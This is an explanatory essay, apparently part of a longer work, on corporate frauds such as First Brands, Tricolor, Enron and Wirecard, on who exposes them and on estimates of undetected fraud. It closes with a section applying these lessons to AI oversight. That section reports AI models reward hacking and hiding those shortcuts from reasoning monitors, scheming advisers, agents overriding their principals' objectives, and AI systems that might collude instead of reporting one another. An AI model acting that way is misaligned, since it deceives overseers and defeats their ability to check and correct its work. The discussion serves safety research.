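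James replied that First Brands had recorded the transfers in its ledger and that De Luca had ignored about $600 million that went back to accounts the company could use. If that figure is right, the net amount would be about $120 million. James also said the report identified no document showing that he had done wrong or directed others to. Fortune (2025) reported that his lawyers had earlier called the company's attempt to link the transfers to his personal spending an "unsupported mental leap". The dispute affects how much creditors can recover from James, but it does not settle whether the invoices were genuine.

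First Brands hoped to repay its creditors largely by suing insiders and business partners. Judge Christopher Lopez rejected the plan on 24 August 2026, partly because it would have delayed payment of at least $222 million in debts the company had run up during the bankruptcy (Knauth, 2026, *Judge rejects First Brands' plan to pay down debts by pursuing lawsuits*). On 1 September he converted the case to a liquidation under a trustee. *First Brands Bankruptcy-Payout Plan Rejected by Federal Judge* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that shortly before the plan was rejected, traders had quoted the company's $1.1 billion rescue loan at about 16 cents on the dollar, although it was first in line for repayment.

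James and his brother Edward, a former senior executive, have pleaded not guilty. The judge set their trial for 13 July 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Founder James Pleads Not Guilty to Fraud* (2026), but James was still awaiting trial on 24 July, Wells (2026) reported in *New First Brands CEO Details Alleged Fraud in Bankruptcy Court*. The charges were still pending in early September.

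### Tricolor's altered loan data

By August 2025, Tricolor had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral but had only $1.4 billion, according to *CEO, CFO, COO Charged In Connection With Billion-Dollar Collapse Of Tricolor Auto*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. Prosecutors say Tricolor created the $800 million difference by pledging the same loans to several lenders and by altering its data so that nearly worthless loans appeared to meet the lenders' tests.

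The second method needs only one lender. Suppose a buyer has missed four monthly payments on a $20,000 loan, and the bank does not lend against loans that far overdue. If someone changes the record to show the payments as up to date, the company can borrow another $16,000. Bloomberg Law's *Tricolor Founder Chu Charged With Alleged Fraud, DOJ Says* reports that Tricolor allegedly counted overdue loans, written-off loans, and loans it had already sold as collateral. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, investors suing Tricolor's banks also allege that some loans involved fictitious borrowers and cars.

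Lenders became concerned in the summer of 2025 because audits were running late and the loan data contained discrepancies. They confronted Chu and other executives, who discussed their response in calls that one participant secretly recorded. On 17 August Chu allegedly proposed blaming some discrepancies on an invented policy of letting borrowers postpone payments. He acknowledged that if an auditor came and asked to see the records on screen, "that would be a problem".

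If the false collateral was spread evenly, more than a third of the loans on each lender's list were bad, and a random sample of ten would have had only about a 1% chance of containing no bad loans. But a loan pledged twice can look sound unless its record shows which lenders have a claim on it.

In another call, Chu allegedly discussed seeking a better settlement from the banks by threatening to blame them for ignoring warnings. Chu thought a comparison with Enron would worry them. The investors make a similar accusation against the banks in their lawsuit, and Chu's motive does not make it false.

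Tricolor filed for bankruptcy on 10 September 2025, owing its largest lenders more than $900 million. Its bond investors were left with claims of about $945 million (Pape, 2026, *SEC sues three ex-Tricolor executives over bond fraud*). Former finance chief Jerome Kollar and another finance executive, Ameryn Seibold, pleaded guilty in December 2025 and are cooperating with prosecutors. Former chief operating officer David Goodgame pleaded guilty in June 2026 (Law360, *Tricolor's Ex-COO Cops To Fraud Charges Tied To Collapse*). In August a judge refused to dismiss the lead charge against Chu (Law360, *Tricolor Founder Can't Ax 'Infrequently Charged' Lead Count*). The SEC sued Chu, Kollar and Seibold the same month.

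### Who could have checked

A factor could have checked an invoice without understanding First Brands' whole structure, by asking the retailer whether it had received the parts and how much it owed. But Global Trade Review's *Weaknesses in US factoring programmes “critical” to First Brands alleged fraud* reports that De Luca found North American factors typically received spreadsheets through an online platform and did not see the invoices themselves. One of them, Leucadia, an investment business owned by the bank Jefferies, relied on the platform's data when it bought invoices. The platform's operator, PrimeRevenue, says verifying invoices was not its job.

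European banks often took data directly from a company's accounting system. European teams at Citi and BBVA declined to finance First Brands' invoices after finding problems with the information it provided. This account comes from First Brands executives, who may have wanted to distance themselves from the American business, but it suggests that a single cautious lender could find reasons to refuse.

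| Overseer | What it had | What it could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| First Brands' senior lenders | Company accounts, allegedly falsified | Bank records, and whether other lenders had claims on the inventory |
| First Brands' factors | Lists of invoices and a record of repayment | Whether retailers owed the money, and who was really paying |
| First Brands' inventory lenders | Assurances that nobody else had a claim on the parts | The parts themselves, and written releases from senior lenders |
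| First Brands' auditor, BDO | Access to the company's own books | Customers' debts and the source of cash receipts |
| Tricolor's warehouse banks | Loan data from Tricolor | A sample of loans in Tricolor's live records |
| Tricolor's bond investors | Assurances that the loans were "free and clear" of other claims | An independent test of the loans before buying the bonds |

Collateral agents and rating agencies also usually have only some of the relevant information, so they can do their jobs as agreed and still miss a loan pledged elsewhere. A collateral agent holds or administers security for a group of lenders, and its contract may give it no right to see what another group holds. A rating agency generally relies on the issuer's data and does not normally check the original contracts.

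As First Brands' auditor, BDO had a wider view of the company than any single lender. Transport Topics' *First Brands Creditor Sues Auditor BDO Over Missed Red Flags* reports that funds managed by Black Diamond, which had lent to First Brands, sued BDO in April 2026, alleging that it missed "numerous" risk factors. De Luca reported that First Brands had picked its auditor so that it could "do what we want", but said BDO's work needed further investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Report Details First Brands Accounting, Audits* (2026). The allegations against BDO remain unproven, and falsified records may have deceived it too. At Tricolor, the SEC accuses Kollar and Seibold of lying to the auditors from at least 2022, according to Octus, a credit-research service.

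The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rules on boards and audits apply mainly to companies with publicly traded securities, so they largely did not cover First Brands or Tricolor. Prosecutors did, however, use an offense the act created to charge Tricolor's Kollar and Seibold with destroying records. One can reasonably argue for leaving private borrowers outside most of the act, because specialist lenders can demand whatever inspection rights they want in their contracts. First Brands' lenders had that bargaining power, but many used it poorly.

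A lender could see warning signs even without access to other lenders' records. James's brother angrily resisted investors' requests for invoices, according to Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Blindsides Wall Street in ‘Black Box’ Loan Fiasco* (2025). Before the bankruptcy, some of First Brands' factoring cost 20% to 30% a year. A healthy company selling to large retailers would seldom pay so much to receive its money a few months early.

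### What a shared register would catch

Lenders' separate records are a much better explanation than complexity for why the double pledging went unnoticed, because a computer can find the duplicates in seconds once two lenders compare their lists. Separate records do not explain how invented invoices or altered payment records passed, since each lender could have tested those alone.

American lenders already file public notices of their claims, but the notices often describe a borrower's assets in general terms, such as "all accounts receivable", and do not show whether the borrower has sold a particular invoice twice. Nelson Mullins recommends giving each asset a unique identifier that stays the same across loans. A shared register could use these identifiers to alert a lender when someone else had already claimed the same asset.

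A shared loan register would probably have worked best at Tricolor, because every car has a vehicle identification number. If two banks had entered loans on the same car, the register could have flagged them the same day. It would not have detected a false payment history, and it could have detected a fictitious car only by checking official vehicle records.

Invoices are easier to disguise. A dishonest supplier could change the number or amount before selling an invoice again, and the register might miss an entirely false invoice because it appears only once. Some overlaps are legitimate, since a senior lender may have a claim on all of a company's invoices but agree to release those the company sells to a factor. The register would have to record such releases or produce many false alarms. Lenders would also have to share information about their clients with competitors.

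Having retailers pay the factor directly would catch more of these tricks, because a retailer is unlikely to pay twice or to pay for parts it never received. Two funds that invested $25 million with Leucadia say it told them it controlled repayments this way, but they allege that First Brands sent the money itself. Jefferies denies fraud. Retailers did pay the financier directly in some of First Brands' other financing programs, but the estimated $2.3 billion that First Brands owed factors came from programs in which it collected the money.

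## How many frauds are caught, by whom and how soon

Tricolor's lenders questioned its loan data before it went bankrupt, but by then they had allegedly lent against far more collateral than Tricolor had. One could say that their checks worked or that they came too late, and the other cases can be read in the same two ways.

### Failure or correction

The known scandals can be read as evidence that oversight fails. Parmalat published false accounts for at least eight years and Olympus for more than a decade, and auditors approved them almost every time. At Wirecard, the regulator filed a criminal complaint against journalists whose reporting proved right. Outsiders often achieved more than overseers, even though only the overseers could demand documents. Courts may punish managers afterwards, but they cannot return money that no longer exists. If many frauds are never discovered, the overseers'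 record is even worse than it appears from the known cases.

On the other reading, the wider system corrects itself even when its official overseers fail, because reporters, short sellers, employees and lenders also examine companies for reasons of their own. A growing fraud needs more cash and more accomplices, so it becomes harder to hide. Once the truth comes out, investors sell at once, prosecutors bring charges, and legislators close the legal gap the managers used. Preventing all fraud would mean inspecting thousands of honest companies closely, so some delay in catching it may be reasonable.

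Researchers can partly test these readings by asking who exposes frauds, how long that takes and how many frauds nobody exposes.

### Who exposed frauds at large American companies

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. It kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, then dropped suits that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. This left 216 alleged frauds, and nearly all of the suits over them ended in settlements rather than verdicts.

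For each case they read about 800 news articles to find out who started the exposure. For example, they credited the *Wall Street Journal*'s Texas edition, rather than Sherron Watkins, with starting Enron's. Share prices fell by an average of 20% in the two days around the events they identified, which suggests that they usually dated the start of the exposure correctly.

The companies themselves revealed 64 of the frauds, mostly after new managers had arrived or a financial crisis had forced a restructuring. Outsiders and individual employees exposed the other 152:

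| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share | Share weighted by fines and settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| News media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Customers or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
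| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Auditors and the SEC, whose job includes finding false accounts, exposed only 26 of the 152 cases, and banks exposed none. The figure for short sellers is the least certain. Dyck and colleagues found five cases in which the news credited short sellers, and added 17 in which bets against the shares had risen unusually in the three months before the fraud came to light. Some of those investors may have expected bad news without suspecting fraud.

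Having more people who might detect a fraud helps less if they all rely on the same information. *Info production misconduct effort and the duration of financial misrepresentation* presents a model in which misconduct ends sooner when more people produce information about a company, but the benefit shrinks if their signals are not independent or if managers work to conceal the truth. Wirecard's partners and trustee appeared to be separate sources, but their documents supported the same false story.

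### What insiders risk and what they can gain

Employees expose so many frauds partly because they come across the evidence in their ordinary work. Dyck and colleagues estimated that lacking inside information made a potential detector 15 percentage points less likely to expose a fraud. The effect was not statistically significant when they gave more weight to larger frauds, perhaps because a large fraud is worth the effort for outsiders to investigate.

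The chance to profit made people who detected a fraud 23 percentage points more likely to expose it. The best evidence comes from a law that lets people who report fraud against the US government collect 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. These rewards are most relevant in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. The rewards did not seem to encourage false accusations, since weak lawsuits were no more common in health care than elsewhere.

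These percentages imply that only about 17 of the 152 cases were in health care. Medical staff may also recognize a false bill more easily than office workers recognize a false valuation. The evidence still favors rewards, because the difference remained after allowing for regulation and the number of management layers in companies.

Unless they are rewarded, people who expose a fraud usually end up worse off. Employees hid their identity in 37% of the cases they exposed. Of those who gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, quit under duress or lost important responsibilities. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors at companies where someone else exposed it. Journalists were the exception, since those who broke such stories tended to have better careers than colleagues in similar jobs.

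The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protected employees from retaliation but did not pay them for reporting securities fraud. The share of exposed frauds that employees brought to light fell from 18% before the act to 13% after it, and few employees who complained of retaliation won their cases. In 2010 Congress added rewards of 10% to 30% of what the SEC collects in larger cases, but Dyck and colleagues' data end too early to test their effect.

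Tips also uncovered more frauds than any other method in a much broader sample. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the latest survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, which its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips revealed 43% of these frauds, and employees supplied 55% of the tips. Internal audits uncovered 15% of the frauds, managers' reviews 13%, and external audits no more than 3%.

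Most of the survey's cases involved employees stealing from their employers, not managers deceiving investors. Only 6% included false financial statements, but the median loss in those cases was $1 million, ten times the median for thefts. They went undetected for a median of 24 months, twice as long as the typical case. The examiners chose which cases to submit, so the percentages may not hold for fraud in general.

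### What ended the main frauds

The best-known frauds lasted much longer than the typical one in either study:

| Company | Start | First public warning | Exposure | Trigger | Main detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 1997 or earlier | September 2000 | October–November 2001 | Its falling share price broke the Raptors | *Wall Street Journal* |
| Parmalat | 1995 or earlier | November 2003 | December 2003 | It could not produce cash it claimed to have | Bank of America, in reply to an auditor |
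| Satyam | 2003 or earlier | December 2008 | January 2009 | Shareholders stopped the Maytas purchase | Its chairman, who confessed |
| Olympus | 1990s | July 2011 | October–November 2011 | The board dismissed Michael Woodford | *FACTA* and Woodford |
| Wirecard | Mid-2010s or earlier | 2008 | June 2020 | Two banks disowned the escrow documents | *Financial Times*, with final proof from the banks |
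| Tricolor (alleged) | 2022 or earlier | None established | August–September 2025 | Lenders questioned its loan data | Its lenders |
| First Brands (alleged) | 2022 or earlier | None established | September 2025 | It ran out of cash | New managers and creditors, after the bankruptcy |

At Parmalat, Satyam and Olympus, years passed without a public warning, although some people had private doubts long before the frauds were exposed. An insider went to Olympus's auditor in 1999, and American investors questioned Parmalat about its cash in 2001. Once public criticism began, exposure took only weeks or months, and the criticism seems to have hastened it. Public criticism does not always work so quickly. Wirecard collapsed five years after the *Financial Times* series of 2015, and critics had attacked the company in 2008, though possibly over a different problem.

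A cash shortage clearly ended two of the seven frauds, at Parmalat and First Brands. It also contributed at Enron and Tricolor, although reporters and lenders had already begun to expose those frauds. Satyam's chairman confessed after failing to replace the fictitious cash with real assets. At Olympus and Wirecard, people exposed the frauds by asking about particular payments and balances. In the larger American sample, many of the 64 frauds that companies revealed themselves also came to light after a crisis. Some companies that seem to have corrected themselves had therefore run out of money, which may happen long after an overseer could have acted.

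### Why the lies keep growing

Frauds that invent profits tend to run into trouble because each year's false profit leaves a false asset behind. Suppose a company truly earns 100 million a year but reports 10% growth every year:

| Year | True profit | Reported profit | Invented that year | False assets so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 100 | 133 | 33 | 64 |
| 5 | 100 | 161 | 61 | 172 |
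| 10 | 100 | 259 | 159 | 753 |

If the managers stop lying after five years, they must report a 38% fall in profit and still explain why 172 million of assets do not exist. If they continue, they need more forged invoices or bank balances each year. Dividends and taxes on the false profits also use up real cash. At Satyam, false invoices made up a growing share of revenue. Olympus could hide its fraud longer partly because it was concealing old losses, not inventing new profits, though its scheme was expensive to run.

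Managers may also grow bolder. Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou (2024), in *Fraud Power Laws*, model a manager who does not know how good the company's monitor is and learns from not getting caught. Suppose the manager initially thinks the monitor is equally likely to be strong, with a 40% chance of catching the fraud each year, or weak, with a 5% chance. After five years without detection, the manager should think there is only a 9% chance that it is strong.

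Checking more often can backfire. If the monitor still misses the fraud, the manager learns sooner that the monitor is weak and may steal more. A model of this behavior fits data on misstatements, in which a few exposed frauds are enormous, but that pattern could also arise because large frauds are easier to find.

### Estimating the frauds nobody caught

If researchers knew what share of frauds normally comes out, they could work out the total:

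Share of companies committing fraud = share caught ÷ probability that a fraud gets caught

Undetected frauds are hard to count because nobody has a list of them. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate how many there are. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old problems, and reporters and short sellers were watching the clients too. Nobody had expected Andersen to collapse, so its clients could not have behaved better in anticipation.

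The method assumes that Andersen's clients committed fraud as often as other companies before the collapse, and that the extra scrutiny afterwards exposed all of their earlier frauds. If both assumptions hold, the share of former Andersen clients caught is the true fraud rate, and dividing the share of other companies caught by that rate gives the normal detection rate.

Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted frauds that had begun before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The counts for each group follow from the totals and rates they published:

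| Measure | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds that auditors exposed | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Restatements, except clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Shareholder lawsuits for securities fraud | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC enforcement releases | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

They preferred the first two measures because new auditors were most likely to find accounting problems. Combining them gives a detection rate of 0.332, or about one in three. In an average year between 1998 and early 2005, 3.39% of large companies were committing securities frauds that later led to shareholder lawsuits. Dividing 3.39% by 0.332 gives 10.2%, so about one large company in ten was committing fraud in a given year. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 0.24 to 0.45, which puts the fraud rate between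 7% and 14%.

### How far to trust the 10%

If Andersen's former clients still had undiscovered frauds, the estimate is too low. If the extra scrutiny exposed 80% of their frauds, for example, the fraud rate would be almost 13%. Dyck and colleagues therefore describe 10% as a lower bound.

But that assumes Andersen's clients committed no more fraud than other companies. If they had committed one and a half times as much, the rate elsewhere would be only about 7%. Before the collapse, Andersen's clients had similar or lower M-scores and F-scores than other companies, and their frauds came to light about as often. The similar rate of exposure doesn't show that they committed fraud equally often, because a lenient auditor's clients could cheat more and still get caught no more often. The results hardly changed when the researchers left out companies in Texas, where Enron and some of Andersen's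 most criticized work were based.

In the same comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded, the two groups no longer differed significantly. This suggests that Andersen's former clients were not simply more prone to scandal.

The choice of detection rate is a larger weakness. Restatements account for 168 of the 189 cases behind the one-in-three figure, and many restatements involve no fraud. A new auditor may also correct a predecessor's reasonable judgment to be safe. The researchers then apply this rate to shareholder lawsuits. Using the lawsuits' own detection rate of 0.47 would lower the result to 7.2%.

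The 10% includes companies that did not invent their profits. About a third of the lawsuits in the researchers' earlier sample concerned failures to disclose some other offense. Sotheby's shareholders, for example, sued because the auction house had not told them that its revenue depended on price-fixing. The estimate for the narrower category of serious misreporting that auditors can detect is about 2.5% of large companies.

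Other estimates vary just as widely. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014), in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, an earlier draft, estimated that one in seven companies commits fraud and that one in four frauds is detected. *A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct* (2014) puts the rate of misconduct at no more than 15% across a range of assumptions about the SEC's chance of discovering it. Karpoff, Koski and colleagues (2020), in *The Prevalence and Costs of Financial Misrepresentation*, used a statistical model of past enforcement cases to estimate that 22.3% of listed American companies misrepresent their finances in an average year seriously enough for regulators to act. Regulators eventually punish only 3.5% of companies that start misrepresenting their finances, according to Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues in *The prevalence and price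 distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation*.

All of these methods suggest that most frauds are not exposed, though none can establish the exact share. This is strong evidence against the idea that the system eventually corrects most fraud. The idea is more plausible for the largest frauds, which attract reporters and eventually need more cash than they can raise.

### Punishment and reform

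In the most serious fraud cases, nearly 26% of perpetrators came out ahead even after getting caught, according to Columbia University research described in CPA Practice Advisor's *Does Misreporting Financials Pay Off for CEOs and CFOs?* (2018). If only a quarter of offenders get caught, more than half could expect to benefit.

Auditors exposed 24% of the externally detected frauds after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, up from 6% before, and the SEC's share rose from 5% to 10%. The increase in the auditors' share is the best sign that reform improved detection, but new auditing standards and the collapse of Arthur Andersen had also given auditors reasons to expose fraud. The data cover only about two years after the act, and they don't measure whether managers committed fewer frauds.

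Dyck and colleagues calculated how much the act would have to reduce fraud to pay for itself, though they did not measure whether it reduced fraud. They put the cost of complying at $19.9 billion a year. They put the average cost of a fraud at 15.6% of a company's market value, so cutting the fraud rate from 10% to 9% would have saved shareholders about $25 billion in 2004.

This calculation appears to count the loss from a fraud's exposure in every year the fraud lasts, although the loss occurs only once. The frauds in the shareholder lawsuits lasted about 1.9 years on average. Spreading the loss over that time raises the reduction in fraud needed from 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points, so the act could still have paid for itself by preventing about one fraud in nine.

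*Corporate Scandals and Regulation* covers over 2,000 episodes of scandal in 26 countries over more than 200 years. They averaged 4.2 a year from 1800 to 1969 and 33.1 a year afterwards. In *Can Regulators Prevent Corporate Scandals?*, Hail, Tahoun and Wang report that scandals tend to follow earlier reforms, and they doubt that regulation has been effective.

However, the number of scandals is a poor measure of fraud. If 10% of companies cheat and a third of them get caught, scandals involve 3.3% of companies. If a reform halves the number of cheats and doubles the chance of catching them, the figure is still 3.3%. More companies and more newspapers would also produce more scandals. Scandals continued despite reforms, but the long record cannot show how much fraud there would have been without the reforms.

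### The frauds missing from the evidence

Researchers can examine only the frauds that somebody exposed. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025), a study of Chinese listed companies, reports that regulators announced 30% of the known frauds in the year they occurred and that 2.2% remained undetected after eight years. The study therefore treats a company with no announced fraud for eight years as honest. But the 2.2% excludes frauds that regulators never found, so it does not show how many of those exist.

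The measured rate of fraud also depends on which records are used. In the data on large American companies, the share caught cheating in an average year ranges from 0.8% when counting frauds that auditors exposed to 13.5% when counting restatements. Karpoff, Koester and colleagues (2014), in *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research*, used 1,099 SEC enforcement cases to check four popular databases for biases.

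Known cases leave out frauds that nobody exposes, which makes overseers look better than they are, and frauds that overseers stop early, which makes them look worse. An auditor who refuses to accept a false invoice or a director who asks for a bank statement may prevent a scandal without leaving any public record. Enron, Parmalat and the others are well known because such checks failed, so they can show how oversight breaks down but not how often it does.

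## Supervising AI systems whose work their supervisors cannot check

Enron's directors knew less about its deals than Andrew Fastow did, but they were no less intelligent or experienced. Some writers on AI expect a much wider gap between advanced AI systems and their human supervisors. In a guest post on Holden Karnofsky's blog *Cold Takes*, Ajeya Cotra compared those supervisors to an eight-year-old who inherits a $1 trillion company and must hire an adult to run it. The child has no trusted guardian and cannot see résumés or call references, and so can choose only by interviewing candidates or giving them trial tasks.

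Some candidates are "saints", who care about the child's long-term interests. Others are "sycophants", who want to please the child now or satisfy the letter of the instructions, or "schemers", who want the company's wealth for their own purposes. If the child asks candidates to explain their strategies, the child may pick whoever sounds most convincing. If the child picks the adult whose decisions are most like an eight-year-old's, the company will probably fail. A long trial would not help much either, because a sycophant or a patient schemer could do well in it.

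The hiring process stands for training. Developers score a model's behavior, adjust its internal connections to raise the score, and repeat this millions of times, usually without knowing how the resulting model gets its good scores. Cotra imagines an AI financial adviser that earns approval when its customers make a lot of money. It might learn to put their money into Ponzi schemes, which report excellent returns until they collapse. If the trainers found out and penalized this, the adviser might become honest or might only get better at hiding what it does. The trainers could struggle to tell which had happened.

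A board is in a similar position when it judges managers by results that the managers report. But a board also has an outside auditor and can dismiss managers or go to court. A bright child could have asked many of the questions that would have exposed the frauds, such as whether a bank really held the money. Cotra's analogy fits best where no outsider has the answer, as with Enron's forecasts of gas prices 15 years ahead.

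### Are smarter agents harder to supervise?

Many researchers now treat the supervision of AI as a principal-agent problem. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws on the economic theory and the law of agency. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists had already defined some of the behavior that AI researchers call scheming, the pursuit of hidden goals.

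The economist Robin Hanson drew a reassuring conclusion from the same theory in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. Hanson was answering Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who feared that AI systems would pursue easily measured goals, such as reported profit, so effectively that people would gradually lose control of society. Hanson's argument has four premises:

- The losses from delegating work generally grow in line with its value, so people who delegate twice as much should lose about twice as much.
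- Economists have found many conditions that make agents harder to supervise, including hidden actions, noisy results and agents who can easily coordinate. They have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, all else equal.
- Economic models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet they typically predict modest losses.
- Anyone who thinks AI will be radically different should have to explain why.

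Hanson's own example was a 12-year-old king or queen choosing advisers. He doubted that such a ruler would be worse off, on average, if the available advisers became more capable.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson consulted economists and replied that the models could not support so much confidence. The models rarely include a principal who reasons less well than the agent, and an extensive search turned up only two papers that did. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, so they exclude harmful actions the principal did not foresee. They usually assume, too, that courts can enforce contracts. Small changes in the models' assumptions can reverse their conclusions.

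Carlier and Davidson also thought Hanson had misread Christiano's scenario. In their reading, AI systems could earn ordinary agency rents (what agents gain from being hard to monitor) for years, and the main harm would come later from how the systems used the influence they had accumulated. Agency models measure the size of the rents but not what agents do with them.

This reply does not show that a disaster is likely, and Carlier and Davidson did not claim it did. They thought new models could help estimate how much AI systems would gain from imperfect monitoring, and noted that competition between easily copied systems might limit that gain. Hanson answered that critics can accuse any theory of resting on unproven assumptions. He also pointed out that real employers often do not know what their employees might do, so this problem is not unique to AI.

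The frauds mostly support Hanson's view of what makes supervision hard. Satyam's managers controlled what the auditors saw, so they did not need to be cleverer than the auditors. At Olympus, help from a bank employee mattered at least as much as the ingenuity of the scheme.

His premise about modest losses holds up less well. The average fraud costs shareholders only part of a company's value, but Parmalat and Wirecard lost nearly everything. Even those disasters ended when banks, creditors and courts took control, and no manager was powerful enough to stop them. The record therefore depends on the same working institutions that Carlier and Davidson found in the models. It includes no agent far more capable than everyone trying to supervise it, so the record cannot settle the most important part of the dispute.

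Early experiments also left open whether conflict between AI agents and the people they work for grows with capability. In a 2023 study cited in a comment under Hanson's post, Phelps and Ranson gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task. Agents based on both models overrode the objectives of the person they were working for. GPT-4, the newer model, behaved more rigidly, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence of a trend.

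### Can ordinary oversight stop all but the most skilled?

In 2025 Google DeepMind drew directly on the history of supervising people in its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that Google's own staff would use. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind argued that a model with the wrong goals could cause severe harm only if it understood its own situation and was as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not meet both conditions.

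The requirement for such exceptional stealth was based on the premise that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". DeepMind reasoned that companies' oversight of employees had historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over the business, so comparable oversight should stop a less skilled AI.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a three-month, part-time review by six outside reviewers. They praised the safety case's clarity but found no case studies, detailed threat modeling or data behind one of its premises, which they called "an intuitive analogy". DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident.

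The reviewers offered two counterexamples. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024 and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 an erroneous software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within an hour. Neither required stealth, but both were accidents, so they don't show how well oversight stops deliberate sabotage. Knight Capital's loss was also less than half the reviewers' own threshold.

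The accounting frauds are a better test because they were deliberate. Several caused losses of well over $1 billion, and some of the forgeries, such as Satyam's misspelled bank documents, were crude. Overseers missed the frauds for years even though the people responsible were not exceptionally stealthy. Estimates that most corporate frauds are never exposed also weaken the premise.

The frauds do not completely disprove the premise. They built up over years, whereas the reviewers had a single incident in mind. Top managers also choose much of what overseers see and can pressure the people who check their work, which an AI system with narrow duties may be unable to do. The premise is more plausible for a junior employee than for a chief financial officer, so its plausibility for an AI depends on how much authority the company gives the system. The reviewers could not tell from the safety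 case which of Google's teams would use the model or for what.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can read this text for signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. For example, a coding assistant might alter a test so that faulty code passes.

In October 2026 Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a Google training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. It was a small run that did not contribute to any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives these results:

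| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about reward hacking in the model's reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of its solutions associated with reward hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, from 100 to 126. The number the model concealed would then have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it disclosed fell from 89 to 80. The model would have seemed to improve to someone who counted only the disclosures, and to improve much more to someone who searched for suspicious words, because the use of those words fell faster than the disclosures.

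In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This suggests that the penalty made the model mention its shortcuts less often. The effect was partial, since the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of them at the end.

Managers who know what overseers measure can produce a similar pattern, as Enron's did when they used prepays to raise the company's reported cash flow. Enron's managers did this deliberately, but the model in Google's run may have had no such plan. Training made the penalized words less likely, while shortcuts that still earned high scores remained.

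A closer human comparison is a company that punishes employees for admitting problems. Olympus employees who objected had to be ready to lose their jobs, so the board heard fewer objections, but the problems remained. Dragan and Popa use the training run to explain why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. That policy is sensible as long as developers also check the work itself. Google detected the hidden shortcuts only because it examined the model's solutions separately from its explanations.

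### Letting AI systems check one another

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI on tasks they could not judge on their own. One approach divides a difficult task into parts that people can check. In another, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person with less knowledge decides between them.

Karnofsky explains the idea in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* with Cotra's analogy. The child asks the candidates to evaluate and criticize one another, and then has to check only a few basic facts to choose one.

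A debate between two AI systems could have helped a director assess Enron's Raptors. One system might have defended the hedges with a long explanation of accounting rules. The other could have left out most of the rules and pointed out that the Raptors would have to pay Enron with Enron's own shares. The director could not have written that analysis, but could have judged the objection and checked who had supplied the shares.

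Debate between AI systems works less well when the documents don't contain the decisive fact. If two systems had debated Wirecard's escrow accounts using only the trustee's letters, they might have agreed on the wrong answer. A useful critic would have told the auditor to ask the bank, but the auditor would still have had to contact the bank.

The AI systems must also be willing to expose one another. According to Cotra, optimists expect that developers can reward one system for reporting another's misconduct, which should work even if the system doing the reporting only wants approval. Pessimists expect most powerful systems to be schemers that don't care about approval. Once those systems were collectively stronger than people, they might gain more by cooperating than by reporting each other.

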